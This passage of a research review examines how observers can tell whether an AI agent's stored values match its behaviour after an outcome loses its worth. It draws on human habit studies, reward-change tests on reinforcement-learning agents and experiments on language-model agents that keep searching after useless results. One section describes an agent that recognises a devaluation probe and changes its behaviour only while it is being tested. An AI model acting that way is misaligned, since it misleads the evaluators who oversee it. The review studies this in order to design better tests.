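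When people had longer to prepare, they made slightly more responses for the devalued pictures and more correct responses for the pictures that had kept their value, up from about 72% to 81%. With very little time, they had tended not to respond at all. The increase for the devalued pictures, taken alone, could suggest that deliberation made people more habitual. But when Rafei and colleagues subtracted one kind of response from the other, they found that people distinguished a little better between the two outcomes when they had more time. Much of the increase for the devalued pictures also came from two people who had done the opposite of the instructions.

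The same people scored 93% at the start on a test of which building led to which kind of picture, but 79% after six days of practice. Those with poorer knowledge of the outcomes tended to respond less selectively. The experimenters corrected the participants' mistakes before the devaluation test. An observer testing an AI agent should also measure its outcome knowledge after training, because the agent may have lost what it knew at the start.

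### Time to deliberate

An agent may be able to take account of a devaluation but not have time to do so. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes the best-known human evidence, a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues. People learned to press one of four keys for each of four images. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then switched the correct keys for two of the images. The group with more practice pressed the old keys more often when people had to answer very quickly, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

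This experiment changed which response was correct rather than devaluing an outcome. Rafei and colleagues gave another 28 people the same six days of training and then made this kind of change. With more time, their old responses fell by about 19 to 28 percentage points, a far larger effect of time than in the devaluation test, so it is uncertain how much a shortage of time affects devaluation tests in people. For an AI agent, the observer can measure the effect directly by comparing copies that choose at once with copies that search further ahead or reason at length. If persistence disappears with more deliberation, the observer should report both results.

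### Training that makes no difference

Schulz and Scheuber's proposed design centers on the contrast between brief and long training, but longer training has not reliably produced habits in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to produce habits this way. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either two or 33 training trials for each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. In another, people pressed keys for popcorn or M&Ms, about 2,100 times in one day or 11,400 times over three days. After they had eaten their fill of one snack, both groups reduced their pressing for it by about the same amount.

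The training may have been too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, a later study with a mobile app, found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. Or healthy adults may form habits but easily override them when they have time to think. An AI agent could do the same, so longer training may have left a stored tendency even if the test finds no difference between the two copies.

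De Wit and colleagues also point out that a devaluation test cannot tell a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, since either one makes a person persist. In people, the test seems mainly to measure weak goal-directed control. Gillan and colleagues found that players who had relied more on a model of the coin games were more sensitive to the devaluation, while other work found no link between sensitivity and model-free learning. If this holds for machines, persistence would indicate that the agent failed to plan with the new information, but would reveal little about how strong its stored values were.

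### An agent that recognises the test

An agent may behave differently if it notices that someone is testing it, and a devaluation probe is rather easy to spot, because someone announces mid-task that one outcome no longer counts and then the results stop appearing. Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal that it has noticed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. An agent that guesses the probe's purpose could stop working for X during the test and return to it later, so the drop the observer records would be little evidence of what the agent pursues at other times.

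Even without any such guess, a language model may stop because that is how people in its training text respond to similar news. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber propose describing the experiment to models from other developers before running it and asking them to predict the result. If the predictions are about right, familiarity with such text could be enough to explain the result. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read traumatic stories and fell after relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers predicted both changes.

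Devaluing X by experience gives the agent fewer clues, because it never reads about the change. The observer can also choose a task whose results normally arrive late, such as sending requests that people answer the next day, so that a test without feedback looks like ordinary work.

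## Reward-change experiments on reinforcement-learning agents

Since 2020, researchers have run tests similar to a devaluation probe on reinforcement-learning agents. They wanted to know how well an agent uses its model of the world, so they mostly examined behaviour and the model's predictions rather than critics. The results are still relevant to interpreting a critic because they show several ways in which an agent that plans can keep pursuing an outcome that has lost most of its reward.

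### The Local Change Adaptation test

The earlier example with X and Y took its rewards from this test. Van Seijen and colleagues call it Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) and modelled it on experiments that detect model-based choice in animals and people. The two goals are T1, whose reward changes, and T2. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside it cannot get out. The experiment has three phases:

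1. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. The agent trains across the whole space until it heads for T1 from almost everywhere.
2. The reward for T1 falls to 1. The agent trains only inside the boundary, so it experiences the fall but never revisits the rest of the space. It gets no signal that anything has changed.
3. The rewards stay the same, and the agent trains across the whole space again.

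An agent that makes full use of its experience should head for T2 as soon as Phase 3 begins. Van Seijen and colleagues' score is based on how much Phase 3 training the agent needs before it reliably reaches T2 from about halfway between the goals, so lower is better. The score does not penalise slow learners. In the grid version, the thorough planner still scored zero when the experimenters cut its learning rate to a tenth, or added an irrelevant feature that made the space five times larger.

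Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). In every phase, they measure the agent's average reward from starting points across the space and compare it with the best possible. They call an agent adaptive if it comes close to the best in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in Phase 1. If it fails in Phase 1, they make no judgement. Phase 3 becomes an optional check for agents that cannot cope with any change of reward, for instance because their learning rate has shrunk over time.

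T1 keeps some of its value after the reward change, unlike the food in most rat experiments. An agent passes only if it then ranks T1 below T2. An agent that lowered its estimate for T1 from 4 to 2.5 would fail, even though it had learned half of the change.

### MuZero and three small planners

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. They added a second goal at the bottom, where the cart had to come almost to rest. On their measure, where lower is better and zero is ideal, MuZero scored about 2,200 at its best setting and up to 6,100 at others, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. MuZero had clearly carried something over from the first two phases of the experiment, because without them it needed more training than Sarsa(λ) did. But even its best score was well above zero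 on a simple task. PlaNet, another agent that plans with a learned model, never learned the task, so they could not assess it with this test.

Wan and colleagues compared three planners to find out what goes wrong. The planners were small enough to keep their models and values in tables. Each learned a model of a grid from experience and used that model to update one stored value per step.

| What the model predicts | Which value each update changes | Adapted in Phase 2? |
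|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random state's | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state's | No |
| Two steps ahead | A random state's | No |

All three did about equally well in Phase 1, so an observer could not have predicted the result from their skill at the original task.

The planner that updates only its current state spends Phase 2 inside the boundary, so the values outside it don't change, even though the planner's model has the correct reward for T1. This is the first of four failure modes that Wan and colleagues identify, and they think it partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero searches ahead from its current position, computes an improved value for that position and saves it, then later trains its value function on the saved values. During Phase 2, the saved values for positions outside the boundary still date from when T1 was worth 4.

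The planner with the two-step model has a different problem. Its model predicts where the agent will be after two actions but is given only the first, so the prediction depends on what the agent usually did next under its old policy. In late Phase 1, the agent nearly always turned back towards T1 after a step towards T2. The model therefore predicts that such a step will leave the agent where it started, which makes the route to T2 look pointless.

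Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured how much this hurts performance. Planners whose models predicted one, two and five steps ahead scored about 1,700, 24,900 and 34,800, where higher is worse. The five-step planner scored about 34,500 without the first two phases, so they did not help it. Yet it was the fastest of the three when the planners learned the task from scratch.

In Phase 2, the two failing planners mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal, so they earned less than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting its reward of 1. In the planner that updates only its current state, the stored values have fallen inside the boundary but are still high just outside it, so the highest value belongs to a place with no reward. The agent probably hovers there because every step away leads to a lower value.

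An observer who counted only visits to T1 would think this agent had responded correctly to the devaluation. Counting visits to T2 as well would reveal the mistake, because the agent isn't working for T2 either.

### Old records in PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues next tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural-network models from images. PlaNet has no critic, and at each step it searches its model for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. DreamerV2 trains an actor and a critic on experience generated by its model, and the actor chooses the actions. Each agent had to hold the tip of a two-jointed arm over one of two targets, T1 or T2.

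Both agents train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. In one version of the experiment, the buffer kept everything, and in the other, the researchers emptied it at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither agent adapted in either version. When the buffer kept old experience, both agents also did badly in Phase 3, and DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even after much longer training.

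The researchers then mapped the reward that DreamerV2's model predicted at each position of the arm's tip. The model overestimated the reward for T1 when they kept the old records in the buffer. When they emptied the buffer, it was right about T1 but wrong about the rest of the space. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared large and small buffers in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023). At the end of Phase 2, the model with the large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1. The model with the small buffer correctly predicted about 1 but had completely forgotten the reward for T2.

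The other two failure modes depend on the size of the replay buffer, and changing the size only exchanges one for the other. A large buffer mixes outdated records with new ones, while a small one loses records that are still correct, and a neural network then tends to forget what it learned from them.

The figure of 2.5 could make devaluation probes misleading. It is well below 4, so a critic trained on this model could show a clear fall in the value of T1. But it is still above 2, so an agent that planned perfectly with the model would keep choosing T1. An observer who saw the readout fall while the behaviour stayed the same might conclude that the agent's choices no longer depended on the worth of T1. They would still depend on it entirely, but the estimate would not have fallen far enough to change the ranking. The observer could detect this by comparing the readout for T1 with the readout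 for T2, as well as with its own earlier level.

The results also show that the error may start in the model rather than the critic. PlaNet has no critic, so its mistake about T1 must come from its model. DreamerV2's critic learns from rewards that the model predicts, so it can match those predictions perfectly and still be wrong about T1. Checking the critic against the model would not reveal this error. A longer search wouldn't correct it either, because it would use the same mistaken reward.

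DreamerV2 trained for 500,000 steps around T1 after T1's reward fell, so it had plenty of experience of the changed outcome, unlike the rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty. Experience of a devalued outcome doesn't guarantee that an agent's estimates will adjust to the new value. An observer checking whether the agent has learned of a devaluation should therefore look at the reward its model predicts for that outcome.

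### Repairs

Wan and colleagues did get one agent to adapt, using their version of the Dyna algorithm, adaptive linear Dyna. Like other Dyna algorithms, it learns partly from experience generated by its own model. It uses a simple linear model in which learning about one region hardly affects predictions about others. It also plans from states the agent has visited, whereas the original algorithm planned from artificial inputs that matched no real state. On Mountain Car, it came close to the best possible reward in Phase 2, even when each action had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one. A neural-network version failed, and its model would eventually have forgotten the reward for T2 altogether.

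Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the problem for neural networks by changing which records the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest record when it is full, whereas theirs drops the oldest record from the same neighbourhood as the new one, so new records of T1 replace old ones and the records of T2 remain. The agent learns which states are neighbours by moving randomly at the start of training. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted, and DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1. On Mountain Car, the new buffer held about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

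The same experiments show that the timing of a test can determine its result. In a small grid task, the two agents with the largest ordinary buffers came close to the best possible reward early in Phase 2 and then got worse, so a single early test would have shown no problem. The agents did well while their buffers held enough new records of T1 and enough old records of the rest of the grid. With further training, the old records dropped out and the agents forgot the areas outside T1.

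Local forgetting has so far worked only on easy problems. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that they changed only rewards, that their environments were easy to explore, and that the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. If the effects of actions changed too, the agent would have to keep relearning which states are neighbours.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes agents that have separate reward predictors for different regions of the space. When an agent encounters an unfamiliar reward, it clears the old records for that region and retrains only that region's predictor. These agents adapted faster than agents with local forgetting. They also adapted when the researchers made the rewards noisy and the area around T1 slippery, while ordinary versions of the same agents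 failed. The method may have suited the test unusually well, because it divides the space according to reward. In every run the agents settled on three regions (T1, T2 and everything else), but many real tasks would not divide so neatly.

### Agents from 2025 and 2026

These results come from agents designed between 2018 and 2020, so current agents may not fail in the same way. But there is little newer evidence on changed rewards. In their October 2026 review, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues still rely on the 2022 results. They conclude that learning a model and planning with it isn't enough to show that an agent can revise what has changed and keep what hasn't. They also note that LoCA resets the agent after each episode and tests only one narrow kind of change.

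Much of the newer work changes how the environment responds to actions rather than what it rewards. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes agents that use their model's prediction errors to detect an abrupt change and then discard old records. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares permanent changes with recurring ones and reports that the usefulness of old records depends on how large the change is and how it unfolds over time, so discarding them is not always wise. The same presumably applies when rewards change. If an owner alternates between wanting coffee and wanting tea, a robot that erases its records at every switch must keep relearning both.

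*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) used DreamerV3, DreamerV2's successor, to control a model car. The agent took about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in the car's handling and about 40,000 to adapt from a simulated car to the real one. The study leaves reward changes to future work.

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and kept all its old records. The critic's average value for states from old tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91 during training, and the model could still distinguish successful steps from unsuccessful ones. But on one old task, the agent's average return ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs, below the 0.6 that Nijjer required before the agent moved on to the next task. An observer relying on the critic would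 have overstated how well the agent still pursued that task's goal.

The actor had lost a skill, but the rest of the agent still held enough information to retrain it. Nijjer froze the model and trained the actor to copy the best of its own imagined attempts, and the skill came back in all three runs without any new experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same imagined experience failed to restore it in all three. The agent was small and there were only three runs. No outcome lost its reward, so the experiment doesn't test devaluation, but it does show that a critic and an actor can become mismatched while both are still training.

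Old goals can also continue to influence an agent's behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on one goal and then on another still valued features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. The study measured these values from the agents' preferences in unfamiliar situations rather than from a critic.

### Planning by agents trained without a model

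LoCA shows that a learned model doesn't guarantee sensitivity to devaluation, but it is equally risky to assume that an agent trained without one is insensitive. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used PPO, a model-free method, to train agents to forage in a large simulated world with predators and food that runs out. The agents' recurrent networks carried memory from one step to the next. To earn the most reward, an agent had to keep its health, food, drink and energy above half.

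The researchers then put trained agents in new arenas and froze their weights. The agents explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. They preferred patches where they had seen more cows, their source of food, and avoided patches where they had met more predators. A simple decoder could use an agent's memory to estimate the agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

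The evidence that these agents plan is suggestive but not conclusive. The decoder worked only if the researchers had also trained the agents to predict their own position. An agent that tends to keep walking in one direction has a fairly predictable future position even if it does not plan. The researchers did not devalue any outcome, so nobody knows whether these agents would pass a devaluation test.

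The agents' weights were fixed, but their choice of patches still depended on what had happened in the current arena. Switching off learning during a probe would therefore not stop such an agent from adapting. The critic in these agents uses the same memory as the policy, so its estimates can also change within an episode. If an observer resets the memory before reading the critic's estimate, that estimate may not match the one the agent had when it acted. An agent's training method does not reliably predict how it will behave when tested.

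### Value accuracy after a swap of rewards

Even an agent that has adapted well to a change of reward may have some stale values. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) measured both performance and the accuracy of stored values after such a change in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*. They ran 1,000 simulations in which learners searched a grid with four sites worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. For the first ten episodes, some learners could watch a trained expert. The expert then left, two of the rewards changed places, and the learners had ten more episodes on their own.

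Some learners were model-free, and others were Dyna agents with a learned model. All the Dyna agents recovered after the reward swap. Keßler and colleagues then compared the learners' final values with the correct values for the new rewards, counting only states the learners had visited.

For four of the six kinds of learner, accuracy dropped two steps away from a reward. The researchers attribute this to a site where two equally good routes split at that distance. The learners settled on one route and stopped updating the values along the other. The two kinds without this drop were both model-free and explored more, but they also settled more often for a poor reward. A readout taken on the unused route could badly misrepresent how much the learner would work for the reward at the end of that route.

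Some of the learners that watched the expert added a bonus to the stored value of every action they saw the expert take. This helped them while the rewards stayed the same, but after the swap the bonus could lead them to the wrong site, and their performance fell at first. Part of the value stored for such an action came from the expert's choices rather than from rewards the learner had received, so someone reading that value could mistake the expert's old goal for the learner's own.

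## Behaviour that persists after the value has fallen

In most of the failures described so far, an estimate stayed high after the outcome had lost its value. A devaluation probe can also give the opposite result: the readout falls, but the agent keeps working for the outcome as before. If the observer took the reading at the point where the agent makes its choice, a stale value can't explain this, and something other than the critic's estimate must be sustaining the behaviour.

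### How an actor and a critic come apart

An actor-critic agent stores its policy separately from its values. *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents* (2017) points out that a stored policy lets an agent select an action with hardly any computation. However, correcting a value doesn't correct the policy. Only further prediction errors can do that, and they may change the policy less than one would expect.

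Suppose the agent in the earlier lever and pellet example can either press or rest. The actor has a single number h, its preference for pressing, and presses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). After long training h is 4, so the agent presses 98% of the time, and the critic values the lever state at 0.9. Pellets then become worthless, and an experimenter places the agent in the pellet state until the critic's value for that state falls to 0. Each press after that produces a negative prediction error. The critic adds half of this error to the lever state's value, and the actor adds the same amount to h.

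| Presses since the change | Value of lever state | Preference h | Chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 4.00 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 3.55 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 3.33 | 97% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 3.21 | 96% |
| Many | 0 | 3.10 | 96% |

The errors shrink as the critic learns, and they stop when the lever state's value reaches 0. By then the critic's estimate is correct, but the agent still presses 96% of the time because getting nothing is no longer worse than expected. If an engineer corrected the critic before the agent pressed again, the first error would be 0 and the actor would learn nothing.

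This example is extreme because the agent has no penalty for pressing. If resting brought a small reward, positive errors would gradually strengthen resting, but only on the few trials when the agent rested.

A wrong critic can also push the actor in the wrong direction. In a bidding task in *Zero Collapse* (2026), a bid just above a threshold was worth about 15 and a bid below it about 10, but the critic's estimates implied the opposite order. This pushed the actor toward bidding too low. If someone later repaired such a critic, the actor would keep the bad tendency until further training corrected it.

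### Running through the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) directly compares what an actor and a critic learned. The researchers used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

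The critic estimated the value of 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An observer with only these estimates would say that the agent wanted to reach the end wall.

To check this against the actor's behaviour, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, while neither had learned to value the coin.

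The coin's reward never changed, so this was not a devaluation. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent had never been beyond the wall, and the critic's lower estimates there may only reflect poor generalisation. The experiment does show that an actor and a critic trained on the same experience can learn different substitutes for the reward. As Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent could therefore pursue the wrong thing even if its critic had learned the true values.

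The agent missed the coin far less often when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

### Repetition without value

The actor's preference for pressing came from past rewards, as a stored value does. Some psychologists think a habit may need no reward at all. Edward Thorndike's well-known law of effect says that rewarded actions become more likely. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* notes that he also proposed a law of exercise, which says that people tend to repeat past actions whether or not they were rewarded.

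*Habits without Values* (2019), by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, uses a computer simulation to develop the idea that habits form through repetition rather than reward. The basic implication, Shenhav told The Brown Daily Herald, is that "repeating an action will lead you to do that more" (*Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019). In a related chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues question the standard practice of equating habits with model-free reinforcement learning, because a value-free habit may not require reinforcement learning at all.

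Suppose a habit's strength starts at 0, and each repetition of the action closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. The strength is 0.65 after 10 repetitions and above 0.99 after 50. The rule doesn't include the value of the food, so making the food repellent doesn't weaken the habit.

Daw and colleagues propose instead that heavily trained rats rely on stored values. Both accounts fit the rats' loss of sensitivity after long training, because more training means more repetition and also a more reliable stored value.

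One way to separate them draws on Shenhav's argument that if habits depended mainly on values, relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change the habit. An observer can confirm that an AI agent's stored value for the action itself has fallen. If the agent still takes the action, a stale value is not the cause. Repetition may not be the cause either, because the actor in the example above also persisted after the critic had relearned everything. To tell these two explanations apart, the observer can make the agent repeat an action that never brings a reward. If repetition alone strengthens actions, the agent should become more inclined to take it. A simple actor should not, because it receives no positive errors.

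| What sustains the action | After its stored value is corrected | After unrewarded repetition |
|---|---|---|
| A stale value | Stops | No stronger |
| An actor's preference | May continue | No stronger |
| Repetition | Continues | Stronger |

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, ran something close to this second test in people. They used two tasks that varied how often people made a response without a matching change in its value. People who had made a response more often in training showed a stronger habit at the test, and this kind of habit was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. The study was a Registered Report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data, which makes selective reporting less likely.

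*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that, in mice, dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked movements and reinforced repeated pairings of a sound and an action, whatever their value. This signal alone could not support learning from rewards, but it worked alongside the reward prediction error and helped stabilize associations already learned. Mice may therefore form habits through both reward and repetition, in which case it would be a mistake to look for a single cause of persistence.

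Repetition has produced habits less reliably in other human experiments, including those by de Wit and colleagues. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, extra repetition did not increase habitual responding either, though people reported that their actions felt more automatic. One explanation given in the paper is that a measurable effect may take weeks or months of practice.

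The nearest equivalent in machines is probably training by imitation, which uses no reward and makes a network more likely to take whatever actions its examples contain. An agent trained this way before reinforcement learning could have strong tendencies that its critic did not help create.

### Cues for an outcome that has lost its worth

A cue for an outcome can also influence an animal's behaviour when the animal no longer wants that outcome. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, Panayi and Killcross (2022) trained rats separately on sounds and levers. Three sounds each predicted a different reward (lemon-flavoured sugar solution, a peppermint-flavoured solution or grain pellets), and two levers each produced one of the solutions. In such experiments, a sound usually makes rats press the lever that earns the same reward,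 even though they have never encountered the two together. Psychologists call this specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer.

In earlier experiments, the effect persisted after illness had made the reward repellent. The rats consumed less of the reward and worked less for it overall, but the sound paired with it still made them press the lever that had produced it more. The usual explanation is that the sound brings to mind the reward's sensory features, such as its taste, and these trigger the press without the rat considering the reward's current value.

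Panayi and Killcross instead gave their rats an hour of free access to one of the solutions. They then made the levers available for ten minutes without any reward. This confirmed that the rats now pressed less for that solution, and it reduced pressing on both levers to a similar low level. Next, they played the sounds. In the stricter version of the test, with 14 rats and one lever available at a time, the sound for the other solution still increased pressing on its own lever, but the sound for the solution the rats had just drunk did not.

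The solution's loss of value does not seem to explain why the sound lost its power, because the effect persists when illness removes value and when hunger falls generally. Panayi and Killcross suggest that an hour of drinking had made the rats less sensitive to the solution's sensory features, so the sound could no longer bring those features to mind.

The contrast between illness and satiety is not settled. Two other recent studies reported that satiety did not abolish the effect, but Panayi and Killcross argue that both are hard to interpret because the rats could choose between two levers and already pressed the devalued one less before any sound played. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reviews the evidence and concludes almost the opposite, that weak devaluation, such as satiety, leaves cue-driven actions unaffected, while strong and complete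 devaluation substantially disrupts them. The obvious next step is to compare illness with satiety in the same experiment, which Panayi and Killcross did not do.

A cue may sometimes lead an AI agent to work for an outcome it would otherwise reject, so an observer should test the agent both with and without the cues that accompanied the outcome in training. If the agent keeps working for the outcome only when a cue is present, the cue explains more of the behaviour than the outcome does.

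### Searching on after useless results

Language-model agents can also persist with something they have judged worthless. Experiments on these agents use judgments elicited from the models, or behaviour alone, and don't read a critic, so they can't show that a critic's value fell. They are still useful for asking why an agent might not act on a low evaluation.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required facts from two paragraphs. Each agent had eight actions, which it could use to search a collection of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword or submit an answer. The researchers could make this source fail by replacing each result with a paragraph about something else. Sometimes the source failed throughout, sometimes it recovered after one to three results, and sometimes it failed only from the third result on. An agent would therefore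 do badly if it always gave up early or never gave up.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model on the copy whether the last result had been useful or useless, so the acting agent never saw the question. Where they recorded these judgments, the seven agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of the agents also called a paragraph with a needed fact useful at least 77% of the time when they first found it, so they were not simply inclined to say "useless". Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. The rest of the time they generally searched until they ran out of actions.

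Stopping would often have produced a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions but answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at the same point, it was right on 114.

**The time-matched measure.** An agent that answers late might be responding to a long run of useless results or just to the passage of time. When a source fails from the start, the run grows by one at every step, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues separate them by comparing different histories at the same step:

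Δ = P(answer | every result judged useless) − P(answer | a useful result, then useless ones)

After five results, for example, the comparison is between an agent that has judged all five useless and one that judged the third useful and the last two useless. If the decision to stop depends only on how many results the agent has seen, it is equally likely to answer in both cases, so Δ is 0. If a longer current run of useless results makes the agent more likely to answer, Δ is positive. The researchers pooled decisions made after three to six results and left out the final action, when the agent has to answer or fail.

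For the four open models, Δ ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative Δ is ambiguous, because an agent that found something useful earlier has a good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a second statistical model that separates earlier useful results from the current run of useless ones. Each additional result judged useless lowered the smaller models' chance of answering by 0.01 to 0.02, so a longer run of useless results did not make them more likely to stop and answer.

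The agents might have judged the results correctly but expected the next search to be better. The researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask three models how likely they were to succeed by continuing and by answering at once. Qwen3-8B overrated continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overrated answering at once, and Llama-3.1-8B underrated answering at once. Even when a model's own estimates favoured answering, it seldom did so. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

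The basic instructions did not mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search could have been reasonable. When the researchers added both facts and a countdown, the three smaller models answered more often, but mostly with their last action. When the limit was sixteen actions, they moved their answers to the sixteenth, which suggests that they were responding to the deadline rather than the evidence. They also made about twice as many searches on a failing source, with no gain in accuracy.

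Other hints worked little better. When told to answer after five useless results, only two of the four open models followed the rule, and only in part. Δ stayed negative when the three smaller models saw a running count of the results they had judged useless. Stopping reliably followed the judgments only when the surrounding software enforced the rule by removing every action except answering. Accuracy on a failing source then rose for every model.

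Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It answered 69 of 100 questions when the source failed throughout. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. This suggests that the model responded to the evidence. However, the researchers had not saved most of its step-by-step judgments, so the comparison uses the known time of the failure and does not directly connect the model's stopping with its own judgments. The response was also incomplete. In a separate run, the enforced rule made the model stop on 65 questions, and on 29 of those the unaided model had used up all its actions.

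The failures were artificial, and most of the controls used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. But the main pattern held on 300 new questions and in a fact-checking task.

### A useless key and an unfinished net

In the grid tests from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the open model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square. Some grids offered two equally short paths, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts, whereas an agent indifferent to the key would have done so about half the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time on these grids, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key.

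In another version, the researchers removed the door that the key opened. The agent collected the key in only 17% of attempts, compared with 100% when it needed the key to get through. But 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

An observer who saw only the 67.3% might think that the agent wanted keys. The 17% makes it more likely that the attraction was weaker and shows mainly when following it has no downside. The key was useless from the start in these grids, so the agent was not persisting with something it once had reason to pursue here. The result is closer to the effect of a cue, since keys are usually worth having in games and in the text that language models learn from.

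*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence with a chosen goal, using an adapted game in which players fill nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. A net holds only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind throws away the progress. The offers vary over time and sometimes jump, which often makes it better to abandon a half-full net.

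The researchers scored each player by how much better switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to persist. An ideal player scores 0, and a positive score means too much persistence. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.49, and GPT-5 scored 4.55. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, scored −1.68 because it switched too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, so the researchers could not calculate a score for it.

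Similar scores can have different causes. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it did switch. The researchers also calculated the value of switching themselves and didn't ask the models to estimate it, so a model that persisted may have failed to notice the better offer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

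### Goal, habit or unused judgment

Zhang and colleagues' agents may have kept searching because they had a goal that searching served, such as answering from evidence rather than memory. One variant of the experiment supports this. The researchers added a slower backup search that still worked, and named using the backup and answering from memory as the two ways to leave the failed source. Three of the four open models, when they left, tried the backup first at least 90% of the time.

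But an agent that wants evidence should also leave a source that provides none. In another variant with the backup tool, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup by the fourth action on only 17% of questions. Its accuracy was 5%, compared with 50% when the main source worked. One could explain this behaviour by a different goal, such as using up all the available searches, but some goal can always be found to fit. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, cite the objection that this makes the role of goals an "irrefutable claim". They prefer to ask when goals guide behaviour, when habits do, and how the two interact.

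The CoinRun agent's behaviour is harder to interpret. It avoided enemies and obstacles as it moved right, which a fixed reflex could not do. The agent may have been aiming for the right-hand end of the level, or the actor may only have learned to favour rightward moves wherever they were safe. A level where the only route to the right-hand end first led a long way left would help to decide between these explanations.

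Habit is a plausible explanation for a language-model agent too. Each search adds another example of searching to the model's context, and a model trained to continue text may carry on the pattern. When one open model, Qwen3-32B, could reason at length, it answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, compared with 11% when it could not, much as people can override a habit when they have time to think. However, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions where the source would have recovered after two failures, so reasoning had not made it more responsive to the evidence. Nobody has varied how much these agents practised searching while keeping the rewards the same, and without such an experiment the case for habit is weak.

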